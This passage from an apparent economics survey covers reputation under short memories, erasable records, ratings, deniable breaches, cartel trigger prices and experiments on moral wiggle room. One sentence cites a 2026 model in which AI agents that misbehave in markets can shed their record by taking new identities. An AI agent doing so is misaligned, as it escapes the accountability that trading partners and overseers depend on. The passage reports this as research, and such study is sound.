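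These cycles depend on when the firm is most tempted to cheat. Liu and Skrzypacz assume that cheating gains a firm more when customers trust it. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, assumes the opposite. Under Pei's assumption, a firm that is willing to rebuild its reputation when few customers trust it has even more reason to keep its rule when many do, so it never gives up a good reputation that it would later want to restore. In Pei's model, customers know how often the firm lapsed in the last *K* periods but not when, and a patient firm can secure its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if *K* is 1. The results hold with a little noise in what customers see.

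Customers can be sure of doing well in Pei's model only if *K* is small. Suppose they remember twelve periods and expect a normal seller to lapse once in every twelve. A customer who sees one lapse in the record knows that the seller isn't the commitment type, but thinks the chance of a lapse today is only about one in twelve and buys anyway. The seller can therefore lapse once every twelve periods without losing customers, as they expected. If customers remember fewer periods, fewer of them learn of each lapse, but those who do learn of one have more reason to expect another and stay away, so a patient seller keeps its rule almost all the time.

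Some real records cover only a short period. Pei mentions that eBay disclosed only the numbers of positive and negative ratings from the last six months, and that the Better Business Bureau ranked firms on their last 36 months. Short records can have these effects only if customers have no other way to learn about the earlier past.

### Ratings and scores

An intermediary can also withhold the evidence that would reveal a firm's type. In a 2011 model by Mehmet Ekmekci, which Mailath and Samuelson summarise, a ratings agency sees all the noisy signals but publishes only one of a finite number of ratings, and customers see only the latest. Customers trust a firm with a high rating and understand from a low one that the firm is being punished. A normal firm therefore has a reason to keep its rule, and low ratings are rare. Customers who see a high rating can't tell whether they face the commitment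 type or a normal firm in good standing.

Ratings alone don't raise the limit on what a firm of known type can earn, which is 1.83 with our signal probabilities. But if the firm might be the commitment type, there is an equilibrium in which a patient firm earns close to its Stackelberg payoff after every history. The agency must keep the full record to itself, because customers who saw it would eventually learn the firm's type. The result shows only that such an equilibrium exists, so the firm and its customers might end up in a worse one.

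Scores can mislead customers who take them literally. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, consider a seller of refurbished phones whose public score counts every honest disclosure of a defect but only the lies that somebody detects. Suppose a seller with 100 defective phones is honest about 50 and lies about the rest, and buyers detect 30 percent of the lies. The record contains 50 honest disclosures and 15 lies, so the score tends towards 77 percent, although the seller was honest only half the time.

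The score doesn't fade, because it isn't a belief about a fixed type. But all the seller's gain from managing it comes from buyers who take it at face value. If buyers know the detection rate and correct for it, the seller's best policy is either always to be honest or always to lie. Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that when the score adjusts slowly, building it up and then exploiting it earns no more than holding it at one well-chosen level. Such cycles do earn more in their simulations when demand is seasonal. They don't claim that taking the score at face value is an equilibrium, so the model is best suited to buyers who don't think hard about how the score came about.

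### Rules worth keeping anyway

A firm's reputation for doing what it would do anyway, such as keeping a rule half the time, can last forever. Cripps and colleagues show that this is true of any behaviour that is part of an equilibrium when everybody knows that the firm is normal.

A firm's patience can determine whether a rule is worth keeping. With our signal probabilities, the equilibrium in which the firm keeps its rule half the time exists only if its discount factor is at least 0.83. A less patient firm would break its rule even if a bad signal made the next customer lose all trust in it.

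Outside penalties can also make a rule worth keeping. Our firm gains 1 in each period it breaks the rule. Suppose a regulator sees the same signals as customers and fines the firm after every bad one. A breach raises the chance of a fine from 0.1 to 0.7, so the fine must be at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to offset the gain. A firm that always keeps the rule will still be fined in about one period in ten, which at the minimum fine costs it an average of 0.17 per period and leaves it with 1.83. This is also the most a patient firm can earn if customers know its type and punish it themselves.

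An inspector who sees the firm's actual conduct can avoid this cost. If the inspector checks at random in one period out of four, a fine of more than 4 for each breach found is enough to deter breaches, and a firm that keeps its rule never pays it. Customers can then trust the firm without believing that it is the commitment type.

### An audience that stays

A reputation can fade even if the firm deals with the same customer forever. Cripps and colleagues report that most of their original results also hold in the later model, which has a single long-lived customer.

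A lasting relationship changes how much a reputation is worth before it fades. Mailath and Samuelson explain that, under perfect monitoring, a long-lived customer may not respond even to a long run of good conduct. The customer may fear that the firm is an unusual type that would punish a show of trust. Because the customer never shows trust, they never see evidence that could dispel this fear.

Noisy signals can remove this obstacle. Celentani, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer showed in 1996 that if each side sees only noisy signals of the other's conduct, the customer has many chances to learn how the firm reacts, including whether it punishes. A patient firm can then secure nearly what it would earn by committing to a whole strategy of rewards and punishments, which may be more than its Stackelberg payoff from a single meeting. The customer must believe from the start that the firm might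 follow that particular strategy. Mailath and Samuelson caution that such complicated commitment types may be less natural than a type that simply keeps its rule.

### Records the firm can erase

Forgetting helps in these models because it doesn't depend on what the firm did. A firm that can choose what customers forget may gain almost nothing from its reputation. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023) studies a firm that can delete the record of its conduct at the end of each period, for example by paying an unhappy customer to withdraw a review. Deleting costs less than supplying high quality. Honest firms always supply high quality and never delete, while opportunistic firms do whatever is most profitable. Customers see what remains of the record, but not how much is missing or how old the firm is.

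An opportunistic firm's bad periods disappear from its record, so a clean record proves little and only the record's length can distinguish an honest firm. If firms last 1,000 periods on average, only about one honest firm in a hundred will have a record of fewer than ten periods, so customers will suspect that a firm with such a short record has deleted the rest. The longer firms usually last, the longer it takes to earn full trust.

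But if building trust takes too long, opportunistic firms won't make the effort. They can cheaply keep their present standing by cheating and deleting the evidence, so they will supply high quality only if each addition to the record quickly brings more trust. When firms last long enough, customers can't become convinced that quickly. Some opportunistic firms must then reveal themselves by leaving bad conduct on the record, which makes longer clean records more convincing. Nobody trusts a firm again once it has revealed itself. Because revealing itself is one of an opportunistic firm's best choices, its payoff from the start can't be much higher than that of a firm nobody trusts.

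Pei proves that this happens in every equilibrium, even if only a small fraction of firms are opportunistic. These firms still try to build reputations. The few that reach a long enough record do very well from then on, but the slow start offsets nearly all the gain. Having honest firms commit to disclosing only part of their history doesn't help much. Whatever disclosure policy they choose, an opportunistic firm can earn no more than it would if customers saw no records.

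A firm may also escape a bad record by starting again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models this for markets in which AI agents trade without persistent identities. An agent that misbehaves and keeps its identity may have a lower score, but it keeps the length of its track record. If it takes a new identity, it loses both its score and its track record.

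## Breaches that can pass for honest mistakes

A firm can hide its breaches by deleting bad reviews or trading under a new name. Often, though, the audience can see the evidence but cannot tell a breach from a mistake. When a parcel doesn't arrive, for example, the customer cannot tell whether the courier stole it or lost it.

### What makes a breach deniable

A deniable defection is a deliberate breach that leaves evidence also consistent with an honest error or a defensible reading of the rule. The likelihood ratio measures how deniable a breach is. It is the probability of the evidence after a deliberate breach divided by its probability after an honest attempt to comply. Deniability is almost perfect when the ratio is barely above one and almost absent when it is in the hundreds.

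Cover can come from four sources:

- **Chance in the outcome.** A careless courier breaks a vase, but vases sometimes break in careful hands too.
- **Private information behind a judgment.** A surveyor passes a house with a rotten roof, and nobody else knows what the surveyor thought on the day.
- **Vague wording of the rule.** A landlord who must make repairs "within a reasonable time" takes two months. Everybody knows what the landlord did, and they disagree only about whether it broke the agreement.
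- **Obscurity that the actor chose.** A builder pays for everything in cash and keeps no receipts, so the client can't distinguish waste from theft.

More observations make it easier to tell a breach from bad luck, because luck averages out. They help little when the wording is vague, because the landlord can rely on the same convenient reading every time. A better test is whether the landlord accepts that reading when it costs money, for instance when a tenant wants two months to repair some damage. Chosen obscurity differs from the other sources because the client can see the choice. A builder who could easily have kept receipts but didn't has already given the client some evidence.

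The definition excludes breaches that are hidden or admitted. A courier who throws a parcel over a fence has broken the rule, but if the parcel isn't damaged, the breach stays hidden and the courier has nothing to explain. A company that says it broke a promise because of an emergency has admitted the breach. But if the promise allowed an exception for emergencies, and the company claims that exception knowing there was no emergency, the breach is deniable.

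The hardest case is an actor who believes its own excuse. A surveyor who earns a bonus on every completed sale may sincerely believe a roof is sound when a surveyor without the bonus would see rot. This isn't a deniable defection, because the surveyor doesn't knowingly break the rule. But the surveyor may have committed one earlier, if they suspected rot and decided not to inspect the roof.

The surveyor's sincerity doesn't help the client who buys the house. A sincere surveyor whose judgment follows the bonus may write the same reports as a cheat, leaving the client unable to tell which is which. The client may still be able to distinguish both from an impartial surveyor, whose errors don't systematically favour the sale. In terms of reputation, the self-deceived surveyor therefore resembles the normal type, whose conduct depends on what pays. But a fine may affect the cheat and the self-deceived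 surveyor differently, because the cheat can weigh it against the bonus, while a surveyor unaware of any bias may see nothing to weigh.

### How much one miss proves

Suppose a reliable actor always tries to keep the rule but misses 20 percent of the time by honest error. An opportunist, a normal type who usually gains from breaches, misses 80 percent of the time on purpose. The audience sees each miss but not the reason for it, and initially considers the two types equally likely. A miss is four times as probable from the opportunist, so one miss raises the probability of opportunism from 50 to 80 percent. If the task is so hard that reliable actors miss 60 percent of the time, a miss is only about 1.33 times as probable from the opportunist (0.8 / 0.6), and one miss raises the probability of opportunism to 57 percent.

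| Reliable actors miss | Likelihood ratio of a miss | Probability of opportunism after one miss | Misses in a row needed to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the time | 16 | 94 percent | 2 |
| 20 percent | 4 | 80 percent | 3 |
| 40 percent | 2 | 67 percent | 5 |
| 60 percent | 1.33 | 57 percent | 11 |
| 75 percent | 1.07 | 52 percent | 46 |

When honest errors are this common, successes can be more informative than failures. With a 60 percent error rate, a reliable actor succeeds twice as often as the opportunist. One success therefore raises an actor's reputation from 50 to 67 percent, while one miss lowers it from 50 to 43 percent. The opportunist's reputation still falls on average. By the log-odds method used earlier for the firm, that reputation takes about 32 results to fall to 5 percent, compared with about four if reliable actors miss only 20 percent of the time.

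An opportunist therefore gains by persuading the audience that the task is hard. If honest actors miss 20 percent of the time but the audience believes they miss 60 percent of the time, the opportunist's first miss lowers its reputation by 7 points instead of 30. To correct its estimate, the audience needs evidence of how often people miss when they have nothing to gain from missing.

### Punishing a bad result when nobody is guilty

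Clarke (1983) explains that, in a cartel like the one Stigler analysed, apparent cheating may be only a statistical outlier. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can survive despite this uncertainty.

The members of a cartel agree to limit their output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. All of them see the market price, which also depends on changes in demand that none of them can observe. A low price could mean that a firm overproduced or that demand fell.

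The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces only its agreed share. If the price falls below it, they start a price war. For a fixed number of periods, each firm produces as much as it would without a cartel, and then they all return to their agreed shares. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. If the firms have chosen the trigger price and the length of the price wars well, the expected loss offsets the gain and no firm overproduces.

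Every firm can work this out, so when the price falls below the trigger, they all know that nobody cheated. They start a price war anyway, because each expects the others to raise their output and its best response is to do the same. If they ignored the low price, overproducing would carry no risk and the agreement would collapse. No firm's reputation changes in this model. Firms keep to the agreement because a penalty follows a bad result whatever its cause.

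Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5 percent chance each week of falling below the trigger, and a price war lasts ten weeks. On average, a war begins after 40 weeks of collusion, so the cartel spends a fifth of its time in price wars that no member caused. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

By their formula, each war costs a patient firm about eight weeks' worth of the extra profit that collusion brings. The figure is less than ten because another war might have begun in the meantime. If overproducing for a week raised the chance of a war from 2.5 to 12.5 percent, the added risk would cost the firm an average of 0.8 weeks' worth of that profit. A firm that stood to gain less than this from overproducing would keep to its share.

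A cartel can reduce these losses by letting its members produce more. Porter found that the most profitable agreement of this kind doesn't restrict output as tightly as a monopolist would. The firms give up some profit in normal times, but they are less tempted to cheat, so fewer or shorter price wars are enough to deter them.

In Green and Porter's model, the members of a cartel punish everyone with a price war because they can't single out a suspect. A customer who knows which firm produced a bad result can penalize that firm alone. But a breakdown of trust doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Economists had often taken price wars as a sign that a cartel was failing, but in this model they keep the cartel going.

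### Judgments that nobody else can check

Nobody in the cartel knows the state of demand, but in other cases the actor knows something the audience doesn't. Canzoneri (1985), in *Monetary policy games and the role of private information*, considers a dispute over the American central bank, the Federal Reserve. The money supply grows faster than planned. The bank explains that it expects people to want to hold more money, so it must supply more to keep prices stable. Critics reply that it is creating inflation to raise employment. Nobody outside the bank can verify its explanation, because its forecast of the demand for money is private.

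Later data don't settle such a dispute, because even if people turn out not to want more money, the bank may have made an honest mistake. Critics have to look at the direction of its errors over time. Suppose honest forecasts are too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and an opportunistic bank adds 1 point to each. After 16 forecasts, the bank's average error would be about 1 point, twice the average's standard deviation of 0.5 points. At one forecast a quarter, collecting 16 takes four years. The test also works only if the bank records each forecast before it acts, since otherwise it could invent one afterwards to suit its policy.

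When a central bank loosens its policy, the public may not be able to tell whether it is responding to news about the economy or its objectives have changed. *What Kind of Transparency?* calls this an "identification problem". The more the bank knows about the economy that others don't, the easier it is for people to attribute a surprising decision to that knowledge. The bank's expertise can therefore hide a change in its objectives, and publishing its data can make such a change harder to hide.

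Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) studies people who can profit directly when others believe them, such as company insiders and market gurus. A dishonest insider who learns good news about a company can announce bad news, buy its shares when the price falls, and sell them at a profit once the truth comes out.

If the insider's information were always right, one false announcement would prove a lie. But if it is right only 70 percent of the time, an honest insider's announcements are wrong 30 percent of the time. An opportunist who reverses one announcement in four is wrong only 40 percent of the time, because some of the lies happen to come true. The likelihood ratio of a wrong announcement is again 1.33. If investors knew this rate of lying, the opportunist's reputation would take about 130 announcements on average to fall from 50 to 5 percent,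 and about 33 of them would be lies.

Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out. This is compatible with the fading theorem, because a reputation can approach zero without any record proving a lie. They also suggest that where honesty is hard to verify, restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary. Such restrictions would remove the motive to lie, though lies could still pass for honest mistakes, and honest insiders would lose the right to trade as well.

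### Cover that the actor chooses

The best-known model of chosen obscurity, in Cukierman and Meltzer's *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information* (1986), is also about central banks. In the model, a policymaker can stimulate the economy by letting the money supply grow faster than the public expects. The importance the policymaker places on stimulation relative to low inflation changes gradually, and only the policymaker knows its current level. The policymaker also has imperfect control over the money supply, so when it grows unusually fast, the public can't tell whether the policymaker's priorities have changed or the growth was unintended.

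People form the best expectations they can, so surprises average zero, but the policymaker can still benefit from when they occur. Suppose an extra point of unexpected growth is worth 3 to the policymaker in half of all periods and 1 in the other half. If growth is one point above expectations in a period of the first kind and one point below in a period of the second, the policymaker gains 3 − 1 = 2 overall, although the surprises cancel out. If the policymaker had precise control, the public would soon recognise each change of priorities and adjust its expectations, leaving little room for surprises.

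For this reason, a policymaker who can choose how precisely to control the money supply may not choose the most precise method available. Cukierman and Meltzer find this more likely if the policymaker's priorities are uncertain or the policymaker cares little about the future. They offer this as an explanation for the Federal Reserve's preference for ambiguity, which Marvin Goodfriend had documented. However, loose control also makes inflation and employment more erratic, so a policymaker who strongly dislikes such swings has less reason to choose it.

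If precise control would have been easy, the public can treat a policymaker's decision to decline it as evidence that the policymaker expects to want surprises. The evidence is weaker if precision is difficult or has other drawbacks, since a policymaker with steady priorities might then decline it too.

### When honest experts avoid looking bad

A suspicious audience can push an honest expert into doing the wrong thing. Ely and Välimäki (2003) show in *Bad Reputation* that the wish to look good can destroy all the value of a relationship. Their example is a car mechanic, and Wolitzky (2024) explains the mechanic's problem step by step in *Reputation in Markets*.

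Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what is best for the motorist, while a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists know which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether they were the right ones. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and to a good mechanic, the wrong one is worth −2 to each, and both get 0 if the motorist goes elsewhere.

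A good mechanic who acts honestly replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces every engine, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. If motorists initially put the probability of a bad mechanic at 1 percent, seven replacements in a row raise it to 56 percent, and eight raise it to 72 percent. Motorists will hire the mechanic only if that probability is at most two thirds.

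A good mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row may find that the eighth car needs a new engine too. Replacing the engine earns the mechanic 1 today but drives away all future customers. Doing a tune-up loses the mechanic 2 today but proves that the mechanic is good, because a bad one never does tune-ups. By Wolitzky's formula, the mechanic prefers the tune-up if the discount factor is above 0.75.

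The eighth motorist can foresee this. A good mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine, whatever the car needs. Either repair is right only half the time and gives the motorist −0.5 on average, so the motorist goes elsewhere. If seven new engines in a row are enough to drive customers away, then a mechanic who has replaced six faces the same temptation with the next car, and the seventh motorist stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though everyone is 99 percent sure the mechanic is good.

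This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, motorists may sometimes hire a mechanic they are unsure about, but a good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Patience made a reputation more valuable to our firm, but it hurts the mechanic because a patient mechanic is more willing to harm one customer for the sake of later ones.

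In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) identify conditions that produce this result. One is that customers can stay away, and when they do, later customers learn nothing more about the expert. Another is that anything the expert could do to attract customers has some chance of looking like the work of a bad expert. They suggest the same could happen with doctors, stockbrokers and the International Monetary Fund.

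The problem can persist even if motorists believe that some mechanics are honest whatever the consequences. In our example, that belief solves it if they think there is more than one chance in three that they have found such a mechanic. But when these mechanics and bad ones are both rare, the honest ones must be vastly more common than the bad ones to make a difference. A good mechanic who wouldn't be honest whatever the consequences still wants to prove that he or she isn't bad.

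Wolitzky also describes a model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser may be unbiased or may always want the same decision. If both kinds of adviser care much more about the next decision than the present one, they give the same mixture of recommendations whatever the facts, and the listener learns nothing. If the listener could learn something from the recommendations, an unbiased adviser would be tempted to avoid the one a biased adviser would make, even when it was right.

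Ely and Välimäki show that the mechanic's losses can be avoided if customers, like the mechanic, have long-run objectives. Limiting customers' memory is less helpful. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, if motorists see only the most recent periods, a long memory still ruins the mechanic's reputation, and a short one prevents this only because motorists never learn enough to change their decisions.

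### Deterring a breach that nobody can prove

An audience that waits for proof won't deter deniable defections. It must attach some penalty to a bad result that may be innocent, whether a fine, a loss of business or a period of distrust. Let *g* be the gain from a breach, *m* the probability of a miss after a breach, and *e* the probability of a miss after an honest attempt. As with the regulator's fine on our firm, the penalty must be at least

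*g* / (*m* − *e*).

An honest actor pays it with probability *e*. If the penalty is just large enough, its average cost to the honest actor is

*g* / (*m*/*e* − 1)

per decision. The ratio *m*/*e* is the likelihood ratio of a miss. If it is 4, as with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, the penalty must be 1.67 times the gain from a breach, and honest actors lose a third of that gain on each decision. With probabilities of 80 and 60 percent, the penalty must be five times the gain, and honest actors lose three times the gain.

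A penalty that is too small can be worse than none. Suppose the audience penalizes opportunists with 80 percent probability and honest actors with 60 percent, and sets the penalty at twice the gain *g* from a breach. An honest actor then loses 1.2*g* on average. An opportunist loses 1.6*g* in penalties but gains *g* from the breach, for a net loss of 0.6*g*. If taking part is otherwise worth between 0.6*g* and 1.2*g* to each of them, the honest actor leaves and the opportunist stays.

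Judging several decisions together reduces the expected penalty for an honest actor. Suppose the audience waits for ten decisions and imposes a penalty only if at least eight are misses. An honest actor with a 60 percent error rate has a 17 percent chance of being penalised, and an actor who breaches every time has a 68 percent chance. To deter even one breach in ten, the penalty must be about 31 times *g*, the gain from a breach, because one breach rarely makes the difference between seven misses and eight. The honest actor then loses about 5.2*g* on average over the ten decisions, compared with 30*g* if the audience penalised every miss separately. This works only if the actor doesn't learn the results along the way, since after three successes it could no longer reach eight misses and could breach without risking the penalty. The audience also has to tolerate whatever harm the breaches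 do before the ten decisions are judged.

Evidence that helps distinguish a breach from an honest mistake helps more than a larger penalty. When the excuse rests on a private judgment, an inspector needs a record of the reasoning from before the result was known. If it rests on vague wording, someone needs to rule on the meaning before anyone knows whom the ruling will favour, though this leaves less flexibility in unforeseen cases. If the actor chose to make its conduct hard to check, the audience can treat missing records as a failure to meet the commitment. This is hard on honest people who lose their records, so it makes most sense where records are easy to keep.

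The audience must also choose carefully which results to penalise. If motorists grow suspicious only when a mechanic replaces an engine, they will get too many tune-ups. They would do better to also check how many cars broke down after a tune-up, so that a good mechanic couldn't earn their trust by tuning up an engine that needed replacing.

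## Laboratory evidence on excuses and defection

The models of deniable breaches assume that a normal type will use an excuse whenever it benefits from doing so. Economists have tested this by giving people the same selfish choice with and without an excuse. In most of these experiments, more people choose selfishly when they have an excuse. But many still don't, and in a few experiments the excuse makes no difference.

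### The same choice with and without cover

Most of this work starts from the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides money with an anonymous recipient who has no say. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between taking $6 and leaving the recipient $1, or taking $5 and leaving $5. Being fair cost the dictator $1 and gave the recipient $4 more. When dictators knew both players' payoffs, 5 of 19 (26 percent) chose the selfish option.

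In the hidden-information treatment, dictators still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves but didn't know which choice was better for the recipient. The recipient's payments were either the same as before or reversed, so that taking $6 was best for both. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but many never did. In the sessions where taking $6 hurt the recipient, 10 of 16 dictators (63 percent) took it.

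The plausible-deniability treatment used a timer instead. If the dictator hadn't decided when it ran out, a computer chose the fair or the selfish option with equal probability. The recipient saw only the payment, so they couldn't tell who had chosen. Dictators had ample time, yet 7 of 29 let the timer run out. Of the 22 who chose, 12 (55 percent) took the selfish option.

Dictators who made the selfish choice in time could hide it from the recipient but not from themselves. Those who waited had an even chance of getting the extra dollar without having chosen it. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. They call features of a situation "moral wiggle room" if they let a person act selfishly without clearly appearing selfish.

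The groups were small, and even if the timer had no effect on dictators' choices, a gap as large as the one between 5 of 19 and 12 of 22 would arise by chance about one time in nine. The evidence that hidden information increases selfish choices is much stronger. In *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the hidden-information treatment with 213 students as part of a graduate course in Pittsburgh. Each student made the choice under both conditions, and the recipient was a local children's hospital. Selfish choices rose from 17 percent with open information to 55 percent with hidden information, almost the same increase as in the original. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had already confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, which makes it unlikely that dictators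 were only trying to impress the experimenter.

The timer hides who made the choice, while the button lets a dictator hide the motive behind it. Dana and colleagues also had a treatment that hid neither. Two dictators decided at once, and the recipient got $1 only if both chose selfishly. A recipient who got $1 therefore knew what both had done. Selfish choices still became more common, probably because each dictator felt less responsible when the other could also have prevented the outcome.

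People may act differently when they have an excuse because they expect less damage to their image, because the norm of fairness seems to apply less strictly, or because they expect to feel less guilty. If an inspector reveals the choice to others, the excuse no longer protects the person's image, but someone who sincerely believes the norm doesn't apply may still act as before.

### Blaming chance

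James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, had dictators divide $20 in front of an audience. Sometimes chance replaced the dictator's decision with a lopsided division. Everyone knew how likely this was, but the audience couldn't tell when it had happened. Regner (2016) reports in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* that dictators gave less on average when chance might replace their decision.

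As interventions became more likely, more dictators gave exactly the low amount that chance might impose, whether that amount was zero or $1. When it was $1, a dictator who gave $2 would have been more generous but would have had no excuse, because chance never imposed $2.

Uncertainty about the consequences of a choice can also serve as an excuse. Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber (2010), in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Ambiguity in Other-Regarding Behavior*, made the recipient's payment under the selfish option depend on a lottery. Dictators chose the selfish option more often when they did not know the odds than when they did. Not knowing the odds let them believe that the recipient would probably do well.

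People can use risk as an excuse not to give even when they know the odds. In a 2015 experiment by Christine Exley, subjects first stated what size of charitable donation they valued as much as $10 for themselves. They then valued lottery tickets that might win that donation. As a percentage of the full prize, they valued a ticket 9.8 points lower when they had to give up their own money for it than when the alternative was a certain donation. They valued tickets less even when the chance of winning was 95 percent. They became more cautious only when caution let them keep money, so an unusual dislike of charitable risk doesn't explain the difference.

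Ahumada and colleagues repeated this experiment too and found a drop of 4.7 points, about half the original. Exley had also found that subjects overvalued risky payments to themselves when the alternative was a certain donation. The replication found a smaller effect, which could easily have been due to chance.

### Convenient mistakes and beliefs

In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) studied a weaker excuse than the risk that a donation won't reach the charity, namely the possibility that a person was simply confused. In their simplest experiments, subjects chose between money for themselves and money for charity, and the only possible error was in addition. According to Quartz, subjects were more likely to keep the money when they learned that one of several charities would receive nothing, even though this added zero to the total donation and should not have affected their choice.

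In a version of the paper reporting on 5,432 subjects, Exley and Kessler found that the addition errors disappeared when subjects did the same kind of task with nothing to gain from getting it wrong. So people who could add zero behaved as if they couldn't when this gave them a reason to keep the money.

Harder tasks leave more room for genuine confusion. Exley and Kessler studied correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping information as if each piece were independent, and anchoring, in which they give too much weight to the first number they see. Selfish motives could make either error more or less common. This is hard to explain by confusion alone, since genuine confusion should not depend on who benefits.

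Of all these experiments, *Motivated Errors* comes closest to testing what happens when people can blame a breach on a mistake. It also shows how hard such a breach is to prove. A single choice couldn't show whether a subject was selfish or confused. Exley and Kessler could detect selfishness only on average, and only because they had thousands of subjects and a comparison group without the selfish motive. The results don't show whether subjects knew that self-interest was affecting their choices. Some may have been like the surveyor whose bonus influences a sincere judgment.

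In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister reproduced every reported result from the original data and code, although they criticised the code's poor documentation. This rules out some calculation errors, but isn't the same as repeating the experiment with new subjects.

People may also adjust their beliefs about others to excuse their own behavior. In a 2015 experiment, Rafael Di Tella and colleagues gave each subject and a partner ten tokens. The partner could secretly accept a side payment that made everyone's tokens less valuable. Some subjects could then take up to two of the partner's tokens, and others up to eight. The partner didn't know which limit applied, so the limit was no evidence of whether the partner had accepted the payment. Yet subjects who could take up to eight were 32.5 percentage points more likely to believe their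 partner had accepted it.

In the replication by Ahumada and colleagues, the difference was 22.5 points. If the true effect were zero, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time. In the original, subjects who could take eight tokens also rated the other partners in the room 15 points worse, but the replication found a difference of only 3 points. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that people may distort only the belief they need, since a subject takes tokens from one partner, not the whole room. Their instructions also made it clearer that partners didn't know how much the subject could take. Another team, using the original instructions, found both effects.

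### Excuses after trust or a promise

Unlike a dictator, who owes the recipient nothing, our firm has asked its customers for trust. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) tested the timer in a trust game, which is closer to the firm's situation. A first player could send some or all of 20 units to a second player, and the experimenters tripled the amount. The second player then either kept everything or returned two thirds of what had arrived, which left both with the same total. If the first player sent all 20 units, the second could end up with 80 and leave the first with nothing, or both could have 40.

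The experiment had 256 subjects, half of whom played with the timer. The timer had no detectable effect on how many second players returned money. First players didn't send less either, which suggests they didn't expect the excuse to matter. The timer also had no effect in a companion game about punishing a player who had taken money. Across both games, second players let the computer make only 2 of 256 decisions, whereas almost a quarter of the dictators in the original experiment had let time run out.

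The published version, *Resisting moral wiggle room* (2014), concludes that concern for one's image is not a key reason people return favours. But with 64 second players in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a change of 10 percentage points. It would probably have detected one of 25 points, roughly the size of the timer's effect on dictators.

Regner reached the opposite conclusion with 202 subjects in Jena. The first player could take a safe payment of 2 for each side or let the second player choose between the options of Dana and colleagues, which were 5 each, or 6 for themselves and 1 for the first player. Without cover, only 1 of 16 second players chose selfishly, compared with a third of dictators, whom no first player had trusted. With the timer, 8 of the 20 who chose in time were selfish. In another group, where the computer overruled half of all choices and picked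 either option at random, 6 of 16 chose selfishly. Both kinds of cover thus brought selfish choices back to about the level among dictators.

The increase may look too large because only 1 of 16 players chose selfishly without an excuse. When the players swapped roles and played again, 3 of 16 did. The two experiments also differ in how much second players gave up when they returned money, which was 20 or 40 units in van der Weele and colleagues' experiment but only one in Regner's. People willing to give up 20 or 40 units may be firmly committed to returning money, leaving few reluctant players for an excuse to sway. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

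*Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (Grubiak, 2025) tests a situation closer to that of a firm that has announced a rule. Pairs of students at an English university could first exchange promises to share fairly, and 42 of 56 pairs did. Each student then had to complete a counting task to be allowed to choose whether to take £10 and leave the other with nothing, or give each of them £6. If they ran out of time, the computer chose at random.

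The students learned how much time they would have only after they had promised. Some had a full five minutes. The task took less than two minutes on average, so nobody in this group could plausibly blame a lack of time for a selfish outcome. Others learned that the computer might cut them off at any second within the five minutes, which gave them an excuse. Among students who had exchanged promises and finished the task, 24 percent broke their promises when they had no excuse, compared with 51 percent when they had one.

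The excuse was weak, because about nine in ten selfish outcomes were deliberate. Of the 50 students who had exchanged promises and could blame a cut-off, the computer cut off only 5, and 23 of the other 45 chose selfishly. The computer would pick the selfish option for about half of the 5 it cut off. The students didn't know these figures, but those with the excuse still thought, on average, that their partner would consider it somewhat likely that they had finished the task rather than been cut off. So an excuse that the partner had reason to doubt was enough to double the share of broken promises.

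Almost half of the students kept their promise despite the excuse. Others were willing to deceive their partner, but Grubiak found no sign that anyone tried to deceive themselves by working slowly in the hope of a cut-off. Students who had been able to exchange promises finished in 103 seconds on average, compared with 111 seconds for a control group without partners.

The excuse had almost no effect on students who had no chance to make promises. About 80 percent of them chose selfishly with or without it, and an excuse can increase selfishness only among people who would otherwise be less selfish. Grubiak suggests that these students felt entitled to the money after earning the right to decide.

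In *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (2021), Loukas Balafoutas, Fedor Sandakov and Tatyana Zhuravleva had a public official receive bribes from two firms competing for a contract. The official often had to choose between the larger bribe and the firm that was better for citizens. Some officials could avoid learning how their choice would affect citizens, but practically none did. One possible reason is that ignorance helps only officials who want the money but would be ashamed to take it knowingly, and few may have fit that description. The experiment doesn't show whether officials would use a different excuse, such as claiming to have misjudged the bids.

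### How many people use an excuse

The table compares selfish choices with and without cover among people who made the choice themselves.

| Experiment | Source of cover | Selfish without cover | Selfish with cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | Unread information | 26 percent | 63 percent |
| Dana and colleagues | Timer | 26 percent | 55 percent |
| Ahumada and colleagues | Unread information | 17 percent | 55 percent |
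| Regner, after trust | Timer | 6 percent | 40 percent |
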